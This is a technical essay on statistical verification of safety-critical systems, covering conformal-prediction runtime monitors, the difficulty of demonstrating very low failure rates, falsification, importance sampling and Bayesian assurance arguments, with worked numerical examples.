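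A sequential test often needs fewer runs. The tester keeps a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much more likely the runs so far are under H₁ than under H₀. Each violation multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each satisfying run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The tester rejects the system when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps both error rates close to 5 percent. A system that never violates the specification passes after 72 runs, and one that violates it in both of its first two runs fails after the second.

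A tester can keep sampling only with a simulator or a system that can be run on demand. According to *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*, a tester with a fixed set of recordings can still reach a conclusion, but can't fully control the probability that it is wrong. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) reviews existing tools and finds that many use unsound statistical methods, so they give wrong results more often than their stated error rates.

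Even a correct result of this kind describes the system as a whole rather than an individual run. In their work on the F-16 monitor, Lindemann and colleagues point out that a system certified to be safe with probability 0.99 may still produce one of the unsafe 1 percent of runs. They illustrate the difference with a random process that must stay between 0 and 3 from step 150 to step 250. Before the run starts, the probability of success is 0.5, which is of little use to an operator. After 100 steps, a neural network's forecast of the remaining steps can be used to predict with more confidence whether this run will stay in range. The forecast may be wrong, so it needs a margin.

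### From past forecasting errors to a margin

Lindemann and colleagues obtain the margin from the calibration set by conformal prediction. Their direct method works as follows.

1. The designers fix the specification, the failure probability δ, the time t at which the monitor will give its verdict, and the trained forecaster.
2. They cut each of the K calibration runs at time t and have the network forecast the remainder. The observed part and the forecast together form a complete trajectory, and they compute its robustness.
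3. They compute the true robustness from the full recording and subtract it from the predicted one. The difference is the run's score, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
4. They sort the K scores and take as the margin C the score in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. In operation, the monitor forecasts the rest of the new run at time t and clears the run if the predicted robustness exceeds C.

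Suppose there are 19 calibration flights and δ is 0.1. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so C is the second-largest score. If the two largest scores are 22 and 41 metres, C is 22 metres. The monitor clears a flight whose forecast stays 30 metres above the altitude floor, but not one whose forecast comes within 15 metres of it. C can also be negative. If the forecaster is nearly always too pessimistic by 5 metres or more, C is −5 metres or lower, and the monitor will clear some flights that the forecast places slightly below the floor.

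The proof that this margin works takes only a few lines. Put the new run's score R₀ together with the K calibration scores, and assume for simplicity that no two are equal. All K + 1 runs are independent draws from one distribution, and the designers trained the forecaster on other data, so nothing distinguishes the new score from the rest. It is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Write r for ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The new score is at most C exactly when no more than r − 1 calibration scores lie below it, which means that it ranks among the r smallest of all K + 1 scores. Hence

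$$P(R_0 \le C) = \frac{r}{K+1} \ge 1-\delta .$$

Ties can only raise this probability. For the F-16 monitor, with K = 5,680 and δ = 0.05, it is 5,397/5,681, or 95.001 percent. Rounding up adds at most 1/(K + 1), so without ties the margin isn't unnecessarily conservative for the score it covers.

If r = K + 1, no calibration score is large enough to serve as the margin, so C is infinite and the monitor never clears a run. Avoiding this requires K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which means at least 19 runs for a failure probability of 5 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent.

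The last step uses the sign theorem. The true robustness of a run is its predicted robustness minus its score. If the predicted robustness exceeds C and the score is at most C, the true robustness is positive, so the run satisfies the specification. A missed violation can therefore occur only when the score exceeds C, which happens with probability at most δ. (This bounds the share of all runs that the monitor clears and that then violate the specification, which differs from the share of violations among cleared runs.)

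This argument doesn't depend on the aerodynamics or the structure of the network. If the designers swapped the network for a much worse one and repeated steps 2 to 4, the guarantee would still hold, but C would be larger and the monitor would clear fewer flights. The strongest point in favour of the view is that a poor forecaster doesn't invalidate the guarantee, whereas a wrong constant can do so in the approaches of the previous section. The one demanding premise is that the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs.

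The theorem also requires the user to choose δ before seeing the forecast. Lindemann and colleagues mention that a user can search for the smallest δ at which the monitor would still clear the current run, which gives the tightest available guarantee, but they describe the result as approximate. A user who does this picks the strongest of many guarantees after seeing the forecast, and the rank argument covers only one guarantee at a time.

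A change of specification is less of a problem. The network forecasts states rather than verdicts, so the designers can keep it and recompute only the scores and C. In the survey, Lindemann and colleagues contrast this with a method that trains a network to predict a quantile of the robustness. That method needs a new network for each specification. They add that a trajectory forecaster may be harder to build.

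### Bounding every future state

The direct method produces a single number, so when it doesn't clear a flight, the operator doesn't learn which part of the specification is at risk, or when. Lindemann and colleagues also propose an indirect method, which calculates a separate margin for each future step and computes the robustness from those margins.

For each step τ of the H steps ahead, the designers measure the distance between the forecast state and the true state on every calibration run, and take a margin C_τ from the sorted distances. The true state must stay within its margin at all H steps at once. The probability that at least one of H events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough to allow each step a failure probability of δ/H. The position in the sorted list becomes

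$$\left\lceil (K+1)\left(1-\frac{\delta}{H}\right)\right\rceil .$$

The monitor then computes the worst case at every step. For a comparison such as "altitude is at least 750", it uses the lowest margin possible within C_τ of the forecast, which is the forecast altitude minus C_τ minus 750. It combines these margins with the usual minima and maxima and clears the run if the result is positive. The designers first have to rewrite the formula without negations, for the same reason as with smoothed robustness.

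Dividing δ among the steps requires many more calibration flights. With δ = 0.05 and H = 200, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.00025. For the 5,680 calibration flights, the position in the sorted list of errors is ⌈5,681 × 0.99975⌉ = ⌈5,679.58⌉ = 5,680, which is the last. The margin at each of the 200 steps is therefore the largest error on any calibration flight, so a single unusual flight can determine it. Using the second-largest error instead would require at least 7,999 flights. A finite margin requires at least 0.99975/0.00025 = 3,999 flights, compared with 19 for the direct method.

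Summing the probabilities also gives a crude bound, because a flight that strays from its forecast at step 120 has probably strayed at step 121 too. In the F-16 case, each step has a 1 in 5,681 chance of exceeding its margin, if there are no ties. About 3.5 percent of flights would exceed a margin somewhere if the excesses always fell on different flights, but under 0.02 percent would if they always fell on the same ones. The method has to allow for the higher figure, although the true one is probably closer to the lower.

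The two methods also differ in which errors they count. Suppose the forecast has an aircraft reaching its lowest point, 790 metres, after 40 steps and then climbing to 900 by step 200. If the true altitude at step 200 is 840 metres, the forecast was wrong by 60 metres, but the lowest point and the robustness are unaffected. The direct method's score ignores this error, while the indirect method includes it in the margin for step 200. With the indirect method, however, the operator can see at which step, and for which comparison, the worst case becomes negative. Lindemann and colleagues suggest using this to plan a different manoeuvre.

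### The aircraft and driving experiments

Lindemann and colleagues tested the methods in simulation. The F-16 simulator has 16 state variables, 3 of which belong to the control system. For each flight, the researchers drew ten starting values at random, including altitude, airspeed, orientation and rotation rates. The forecaster was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory for earlier inputs. It received only the altitudes up to step 230, 2.3 seconds into the flight.

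The researchers took the margin C from the 5,680 calibration flights and tested it on the 100 held-out flights. They first checked that a flight satisfied the specification if its predicted robustness exceeded C, which held for all 100. They then checked the bound itself, that the score was at most C, which held for 96. For the indirect method, the implication also held for all 100 flights. Its margins grew as it forecast further ahead, and its robustness estimates were visibly more conservative than those of the direct method.

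The second study used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car had to keep its lane through a long 180-degree left turn. It used two neural controllers, one that had learned by imitation and one that relied on a control barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. The sign of this function marks the states from which the car can stay safe. The simulator added random noise to the steering commands and varied the starting position. An earlier analysis had found that some runs violated the requirements, so the monitor had violations to predict.

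Both specifications concern the car's distance from the centre of the lane, in the simulator's units. The first is a safety requirement that this distance never exceed 2.25 after the first ten seconds. The second is a recovery requirement that whenever the distance reaches 1.25, a five-second period at or below 1.25 must begin within five seconds. The researchers had 1,000 runs for each controller and kept 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. Both monitors produced a verdict at about the same point in the turn.

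| Held-out test, 100 runs each | Implication held | Score at most C |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, direct method | 100 | 96 |
| F-16, indirect method | 100 | not reported |
| Driving, safety, imitation controller | 99 | 95 |
| Driving, safety, barrier controller | 100 | 95 |
| Driving, recovery, imitation controller | 99 | 98 |
| Driving, recovery, barrier controller | 98 | 92 |

The driving study used only the direct method. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the indirect method's margins become infinite beyond 10 future steps.

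Lindemann and colleagues write that the implication counts confirm their theorems, and they use the same word for 98 as for 100. Someone who holds that the proof supplies the guarantee would object that the rank argument needs no confirmation. The counts do check the surrounding work, since a programming error in the margin, or test runs from a different source, could have produced many more failures. They are consistent with the theorem, which allows a 5 percent failure rate, but a somewhat worse monitor could easily get 96 successes in 100 too. The implication is also the easier of the two checks to pass, because it holds automatically for every run that the monitor does not clear, so each of the four failures in the driving study is a missed violation.

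The researchers state before giving any results that their tests depart from the theorem in one respect. The guarantee is marginal, so a strict test would draw a new calibration set for every held-out run, but they fixed one set in advance and used it for all 100 test runs. They argue that redrawing is impractical and makes little difference when the calibration set is large. That is persuasive for the 5,680 flights. But with only 200 driving runs, the coverage of a single margin can differ noticeably from 95 percent, and the 100 tests estimate that margin's coverage rather than the theorem's average over calibration sets.

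### What later work has added

The survey includes a new F-16 experiment that follows the theorem more closely. Lindemann and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times, each time with 700 new calibration flights and 200 new test flights. The specification required the aircraft to stay at or above 100 feet, and to fly no faster than 650 feet per second when below 300 feet. With δ = 0.05, the direct method averaged 93.4 percent coverage, a shortfall small enough that it could be chance. When they calculated coverage separately for each calibration set, the results scattered around 95 percent, as the theory predicts. The survey also describes a variant that uses a score slightly higher in the sorted list, which gives a calibration-conditional guarantee for the one margin in use.

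The indirect method has changed more. The survey recommends one score for the whole run instead of a separate margin for each step, each with its own share of δ. The designers first use a separate set of runs to find the typical size of the error at each step, for instance the largest error seen there. They divide each calibration run's error at each step by that step's typical size, and the largest ratio is the run's score. One margin C on this score covers all the steps.

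Suppose the typical error sizes are 10 metres at 50 steps ahead and 40 metres at 200 steps. A flight with errors of 8 and 36 metres has ratios of 0.8 and 0.9, so its score is the larger ratio, 0.9. If the calibration set gives C = 1.1, the margins are 11 and 44 metres. Without the division, the large errors at step 200 would determine the score, and the same wide margin would apply at step 50. Each run still has one score, so the rank argument holds as before, provided the typical sizes come from runs outside the calibration set.

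Lindemann and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated pedestrians, with 20-step forecasts, 596 calibration runs and a coverage target of 95 percent. Splitting δ gave 99.4 percent coverage, while the single score gave 94.6 percent with smaller regions around the forecasts. With δ/20 and 596 runs, the first approach again has to use the largest error at every step. For the F-16 specification with its 200 steps, the single score would reduce the minimum calibration set from 3,999 flights to 19, plus the runs that set the sizes. The original indirect method thus needed so many flights mainly because of its crude sum of probabilities. Even with the single score, the indirect method is still somewhat conservative, because the monitor assumes the worst state at every step, and the method's coverage in the new F-16 experiment was well above 95 percent. The survey calls the direct method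 "accurate" and the indirect one "interpretable".

Conformal prediction can also be used for statistical model checking. Before deployment there is no forecast to correct, so the score is the negative of a run's true robustness. In the survey's example, a neural network balances a pole on a cart, and the specification limits the pole's angle to 0.2 and the cart's position to 4.5 for 228 steps. Over 500 repetitions, with calibration sets of 100, 300 and 500 runs, C averaged about −0.113. The robustness of a new run is therefore at least about 0.113 with 95 percent probability. This bound shows how much margin the controller has, which a satisfaction rate alone wouldn't show.

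Lindemann and colleagues also describe a yes-or-no version, where the score only records whether the run satisfied the specification. With δ = 0.05 and 19 calibration runs that all satisfy the specification, the method gives a probability of at least 95 percent that a new run will satisfy it. But a system that succeeds only 90 percent of the time has a 13.5 percent chance of producing 19 successful runs. The rank argument bounds the probability that 19 runs succeed and a twentieth then fails, averaged over all possible sets of 19 runs. The exact binomial bound applies to the particular system being tested. At 95 percent confidence, it allows a failure rate of up to 14.6 percent after 19 successful runs, and it takes 59 successful runs to bring that down to 5 percent. Both calculations are correct, but a certificate that quotes only "95 percent" doesn't show which one was used.

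The survey also gives robust versions of the monitors, which widen the margin to allow for a limited difference between calibration and deployment.

Other recent work reintroduces a partial model of the system. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) argue that monitors learned directly from data need many samples and are often inaccurate because they don't use the system's structure. They instead learn an interval hidden Markov model from simulation runs. In a hidden Markov model, the system moves between states with certain probabilities, and the monitor sees only noisy observations of those states. In the interval version, each probability is known only to lie within a range, which can narrow with more runs. For any sequence of observations, the monitor reports the highest risk of a violation that any model within the ranges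 allows. If the system's true probabilities all lie within these ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would.

In their experiments, these monitors reached a level of safety and accuracy that the purely data-driven ones did not match with the same amount of data. The conformal guarantee still holds however inaccurate the forecaster is, but the forecaster's accuracy affects how many safe runs a monitor can clear. These monitors also require someone to list the states and possible transitions in advance, for example from Newtonian physics, and they are no longer guaranteed to be cautious if the true probabilities fall outside the learned ranges.

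*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) deals with specifications that the conformal monitors exclude. Those monitors require every time window to be bounded, because their designers need to know the true robustness of each calibration run. A requirement such as "every request eventually receives an answer" has no deadline, so no finite recording can settle whether it holds. Fischer cites an earlier study in which a conventional three-verdict monitor could only ever return "inconclusive" for 43 of 97 common specifications.

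Fischer's monitor uses only the run in progress, with no calibration set. Fischer assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. From the states and transitions seen so far, the monitor builds the chain most likely to have produced them. Fischer proves that a continuation of the run in this chain satisfies the specification with probability either 0 or 1, so the monitor can always return true or false. It also returns a confidence level, a lower bound on how much better this chain fits the run than any chain that would give the opposite verdict. The verdict is eventually correct, and the confidence then grows without limit.

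To compute the confidence, the monitor needs a lower limit on the probability of every transition in the system. Suppose a server has been answering requests in a steady loop, and the verdict would be wrong only if there is an unseen transition from one state of the loop to a state where the server stops answering. If that transition has a probability of at least 1 percent per visit, the chance of not seeing it in 300 visits is at most 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If its probability could be one in a million, 300 visits without seeing it are almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. The engineer can't get this limit from the recording and has to know it from elsewhere.

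## The view that random trajectories say little about rare failures

Fischer's difficulty with very improbable transitions also arises for whole trajectories, and some researchers therefore conclude that randomly drawn runs can't support the claims that matter most for safety. Their standard example is aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit for civil airliners of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this limit would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The limit excludes software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini consider this exemption unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

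### How many clean runs a low failure rate requires

By the exact binomial bound, a tester who wants to rule out failure rates above p with 95 percent confidence needs

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

runs, all of them clean.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Duration at one hour per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 2.5 days |
| 1 percent | 299 | 12.5 days |
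| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4 months |
| one in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| one in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. They calculated that a test of a single system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure, and that a test of 10,000 copies at once would still run for 114 years. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

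Simulation weakens this argument. If a simulated hour takes one second on one processor core, 10,000 cores can simulate three billion hours in about three and a half days. Butler and Finelli considered faster-than-real-time testing and expected little from it, because real-time software usually takes up most of its computer's capacity and a tester also has to check every answer. Hardware has improved a great deal since, so the more durable objection is that the bound from such a test holds only for the simulator, and confirming that the simulator is accurate to one part in a billion would take the same flights it was meant to replace.

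Engineers might also shorten the test by extrapolating from the faults they have already found and repaired. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the target. According to the line, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so those that remain are hard to find and removing them improves reliability little. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

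Redundancy can make a very low failure rate easier to establish, but only if the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, the system takes a majority vote, and each version fails on one input in a million, a rate that a test can easily establish. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even a long test may not reveal coincident failures. If they occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing has a 92 percent chance of producing none.

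Multiplying the failure rates of a learned controller and a learned monitor gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. If both networks learned from the same recordings, they may well go wrong on the same unfamiliar runs, so two failure rates of one in a thousand don't justify a claim of one in a million.

### The mileage of driverless cars

Driverless cars test how far sampling can go with a large budget. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would require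 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Fleets have since outgrown that assumption. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the pace it had reported earlier, over 4 million miles a week, it passed 275 million in the first days of July and should have passed 350 million by December. But the threshold of 275 million applies only to a record without deaths. By the same statistics, one death raises it to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's headline figure, a rate 95 percent below that of human drivers, counts crashes that cause deaths or serious injuries together. The cars also drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads. If a company changes its software along the way, its total mileage combines the records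 of different systems.

More common events are much easier to measure. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where people would have had about 203, a gap far too large to be chance. So the infeasibility argument applies only to failures that are rare compared with the number of runs testers can collect. For road deaths, a commercial fleet did eventually drive enough miles to measure the rate, but only after the cars were in service.

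### How much a clean result should change a belief

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 percent. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the observer must already have seen a billion.

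Prior evidence can enter this formula as b additional hours of failure-free running, so that t₀ becomes b + t₀. An observer who wants even odds of running a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, therefore has to start with b = 999,000. The test supplies a thousandth of the total, and the rest comes from what the observer believed beforehand.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the weight of a clean result directly. The setting is a test that tries to provoke harmful outputs from an AI model, but the mathematics applies to any independent runs. It compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is only rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For n clean runs it is

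$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. As p shrinks with n fixed, both numbers in the fraction approach 1, and so does the ratio. For exactly one failure in n runs, the ratio is

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1},$$

which approaches 1/r instead.

One column of Kaur's table compares failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 over 520 runs. If no run fails, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.974, so someone who gave the higher rate a 50 percent chance would move to 49.3 percent. If one run fails, the ratio is 1.95 and the same person would move to 66 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as the result with no failures.

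When failures are common, the order reverses, and a clean test carries more evidence than a test with one failure. If the candidate rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 runs with no failures carry 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 runs with one. Both results favour the lower rate, because the higher one predicts about five failures. When the lower rate is half the higher (r = 1/2), the two results carry equal evidence at a higher rate of about 0.69/n, which is 0.7 percent for a test of 100 runs. A clean test of 100 runs is strong evidence that the failure rate is 2.5 percent rather than 5 percent, but almost no evidence that it is one in two million rather than one in a million.

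### Searching for failures

If one failure can outweigh a set of runs with no failures, it makes sense to search for failures. Falsification does this by choosing the system's inputs to minimize robustness. Robustness shows whether each change to the inputs brings the run closer to failure, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict offers no guidance until the search finds a failure.

Suppose an aircraft would clear its altitude floor by 14 metres in still air, but meets ten gusts. Each gust raises or lowers its lowest point by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the effects add up. The aircraft violates the specification if it loses 14 metres or more in total, which happens on about one flight in 209,000. A tester who draws gusts at random would therefore need about 209,000 simulations on average to see one violation.

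A search can start from still air and change one gust at a time. Setting the first gust to 2 metres downwards lowers the robustness from 14 to 12, so the search keeps the change. After eight gusts the robustness is −2, and the search has found a failure. Even if it tried the wrong direction first for every gust, it would need only 17 simulations. Real systems respond less simply, so practical tools use general optimisers, such as simulated annealing, instead of this rule.

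The method depends on robustness falling gradually as the inputs approach a failure. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures tend to come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. If a network misreads one unusual pattern on a runway, the robustness may stay at 14 for every image without that pattern, in which case a search guided by robustness does no better than chance.

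Poorly matched units can also misdirect the search. In the cart-and-pole example of Lindemann and colleagues, with limits of 0.2 for the pole's angle and 4.5 for the cart's position, the position has no effect on the robustness until the cart is within 0.2 of its limit. Until then, only the angle guides the search, and nothing directs it towards runs in which the cart leaves the track. Dividing each margin by its limit largely solves this.

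A search may also return a failure that is too improbable to matter. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely failure. It treats the choice of disturbances as a game played step by step, usually with reinforcement learning or tree search, and maximises a score such as

$$\sum_t \ln p(u_t)\;-\;\lambda\max(\rho,0),$$

where p(u_t) is the probability density of the disturbance at step t, ρ is the robustness of the finished run and λ is a large penalty. While the run satisfies the specification, the penalty pushes the search towards a violation. Once the run violates it, only the likelihood counts. In the gust example, the best-scoring failure spreads the loss evenly, with ten gusts of 1.4 metres. That sequence is about 490 times as likely as eight gusts of 2 metres and two of zero.

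Neither method provides a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not how often it happens, and that a search that finds no counterexample doesn't yield a rate either. The search selects its runs instead of sampling them at random, so the binomial bound doesn't apply to them.

A search that finds no failure can be evidence of safety if we know how often it finds failures in safe and unsafe systems. In an illustration by Kaur, a search finds a failure in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A passive test at a failure rate of one in a thousand would need about 4,400 clean runs to provide equally strong evidence. The 90 percent figure has to be measured by running the search on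 a system known to have the fault, for instance because an engineer planted it. The search counts as one trial, however many simulations it used, because each simulation depended on the ones before.

### From a found failure to a failure rate

Importance sampling uses knowledge of where failures occur to estimate how often they occur. The tester draws runs from an altered distribution that produces many failures, then weights each run to correct for the change. If p is the original density and q the altered one, a run x gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the average over all runs, counting each failed run as its weight and each successful run as zero.

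In the gust example, the shift based on the most likely failure moves every gust downwards by 1.4 metres on average. About half of the simulated flights then violate the specification. A flight that loses L metres in total has the weight e^(9.8 − 1.4L), so one that loses 15 metres counts as about 0.000014 of a failure. With 1,000 flights, the standard error is about 7 percent of the true rate. Ordinary random sampling would need around 42 million flights to match that precision.

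The estimate can miss a kind of failure that the search didn't find. Suppose the aircraft also stalls if updraughts lift it by 14 metres in total, which is exactly as likely as the loss. The true failure rate is then twice as high, but the shifted gusts will essentially never produce a stall, so the estimate doesn't change and its standard error still appears to be 7 percent. The tester can guard against this by drawing 100 of the 1,000 flights from the original distribution, but those flights can only rule out an unknown kind of failure that occurs on more than 3 percent of flights.

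Ray and Thakkar therefore accept importance sampling only with a certificate, which is a bound on its error that holds for a finite sample no matter when the tester stops. Such bounds exist when the weights have a known maximum. Many rare-event methods report only a point estimate, or an interval that is accurate for very large samples. Importance sampling gives reliable rates for known kinds of failure, but excluding unknown kinds still requires a very large sample or a proof.

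### Proving most of the input space

A proof can exclude unknown failures in the regions it covers, which leaves only the remainder to sample. Suppose a proof shows that failures can occur only in a region that receives a share w of the inputs. If runs in this region fail with probability p_R, the overall failure rate is w × p_R. To show that it is at most τ, the tester needs

$$n\ge\frac{3w}{\tau}$$

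clean runs, all drawn from inside the region. For a target of one in a billion, Ray and Thakkar calculate that three billion runs fall to three million if the proof leaves a thousandth of the inputs, and to 3,000 if it leaves a millionth. If the remainder is itself no larger than a billionth, no runs are necessary.

Their tool, DiSE, applies this to ordinary programs. It divides the inputs along the program's own branches and uses an automatic solver to try to prove that the outcome is the same throughout each branch. Where the solver fails, DiSE samples within the branch. In the introductory example, small inputs are much more common than large ones, and the program always returns "safe" for inputs below 50. One call to the solver proves this, which covers 99.43 percent of the probability. Each run in the remaining 0.57 percent is worth 176 runs drawn from all inputs.

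Ray and Thakkar compared DiSE with plain random sampling on a program that flags heavy loads, which make up 0.67 percent of its inputs. Each method had to decide whether this rate was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs however close the threshold was to the rate. When the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the rate, plain sampling had still not decided after 200,000 runs. Results were mixed on 126 programs from a software verification competition. DiSE determined the rate exactly for 59 of them and plain sampling for none. But plain sampling typically gave narrower intervals, with a median half-width of 0.0005 against 0.0030 for DiSE.

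This approach can support a claim of one in a billion for conventional code with a known distribution of inputs. DiSE assumes a deterministic program with whole-number inputs, and the distribution must be accurate in its rarest parts. If the unproved region receives a hundred-thousandth of the inputs instead of a millionth, 3,000 clean runs support a claim of only one in a hundred million. For systems that steer by camera, the proofs don't yet cover enough. Geng and colleagues left 56 percent of the starting states in their braking task undecided. Even if their proof held for the real car and every starting state were equally likely, supporting a claim of one in a billion would still take about 1.7 billion clean runs.

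### Adding evidence from before the test

The other reply is to accept that confidence in very low failure rates has to come mostly from prior evidence, and to use that evidence cautiously. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that uncertainty about such claims is inevitable and expert judgement will continue to play a part in them. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the expert to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can do credibly. Conservative Bayesian inference instead asks for one or two statements and assumes the worst distribution of belief consistent with them.

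Suppose engineers have proved a controller correct, and an expert is 95 percent sure that the proof and its premises hold, in which case the failure rate is zero. The expert has no view on the failure rate in the other 5 percent of cases. Let x = 0.05 be the doubt. If the remaining belief all sits on one failure rate p, then after n clean runs the probability that the next run fails is

$$\frac{x\,p\,(1-p)^n}{(1-x)+x\,(1-p)^n}.$$

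The conservative answer is the largest value of this expression over all p, and spreading the 5 percent over several rates can't give a larger one. The maximum occurs near p = 1/n, because a much higher p would almost certainly have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower p is unlikely to cause one on the next run. For x = 0.05 the maximum is about 0.019/n, or 1 in 53,000 after 1,000 clean runs. An observer with no prior opinion would put the probability at about 1 in 1,000. To lower the conservative answer to one in a billion, the tester needs 19 million clean runs, which is still a lot for physical tests.

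Prior belief helps more with claims about a whole fleet. If the expert is 95 percent sure that the failure rate is zero, the probability that any aircraft ever fails in this way is at most 5 percent, however long the fleet flies. This bound requires no test runs, and it is lower than the 10 percent chance of a failure that 1,000 aircraft would have over 30 years at a rate of one in a billion hours. Clean runs then reduce the risk of an early failure if the expert is wrong.

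The argument now depends on whether the 95 percent is justified. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion of a development method and judges it by its record. After n successes in n projects, the observer should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Reaching 95 percent takes 18 straight successes, and someone would have to know that all 18 products were free of such faults. Littlewood and Strigini also thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no examples. A formally verified monitor such as VeriMon is arguably an example today, so an expert could defend a high prior for the monitor's code. A neural network that forecasts the next two seconds of a flight has neither a comparable proof nor a record of 18 fault-free predecessors.

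## How many calibration and test trajectories a coverage check needs

A monitor with 95 percent coverage fails on about one run in twenty, so a tester can observe plenty of failures but will have difficulty telling 95 percent coverage from slightly lower coverage. Chance affects the measured coverage in two ways. The calibration set that the designers draw determines the margin C and therefore the monitor's true coverage. The share of the tester's held-out runs that stay within C then differs from the true coverage by luck. More held-out runs bring that share closer to the true coverage without changing the true coverage itself.

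### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The spread of coverage over calibration sets has an exact form, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit to Vladimir Vovk. The margin is the r-th smallest of K calibration scores, with r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. Replace every score by its percentile among all the scores the system could produce, so that a score higher than 90 percent of them becomes 0.9. If the runs are independent and ties don't occur, these percentiles are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the system and the forecaster. A new run stays within C with a probability equal to C's own percentile. The true coverage is therefore the r-th smallest of K evenly spread random numbers, and it lies below a value c exactly when at least r of the K numbers do:

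$$P(\text{coverage}<c)=\sum_{j=r}^{K}\binom{K}{j}c^{\,j}(1-c)^{K-j}.$$

This is the beta distribution with parameters r and K + 1 − r. Its mean is r/(K + 1), which equals the marginal guarantee. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), ties between scores can only make the coverage higher than this distribution predicts.

For the driving monitors of Lindemann and colleagues, K = 200 and δ = 0.05 give r = 191, so the coverage follows Beta(191, 10). The table compares this distribution with those for other calibration sets at the same δ, including the 5,680 flights of the F-16 study.

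| Calibration runs | Law of the coverage | Range for 95 percent of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 93 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(96, 5) | 90.1 to 98.4 percent | 16 percent |
| 200 | Beta(191, 10) | 91.6 to 97.6 percent | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | Beta(951, 50) | 93.6 to 96.3 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 5,680 | Beta(5397, 284) | 94.4 to 95.6 percent | below one in a million |

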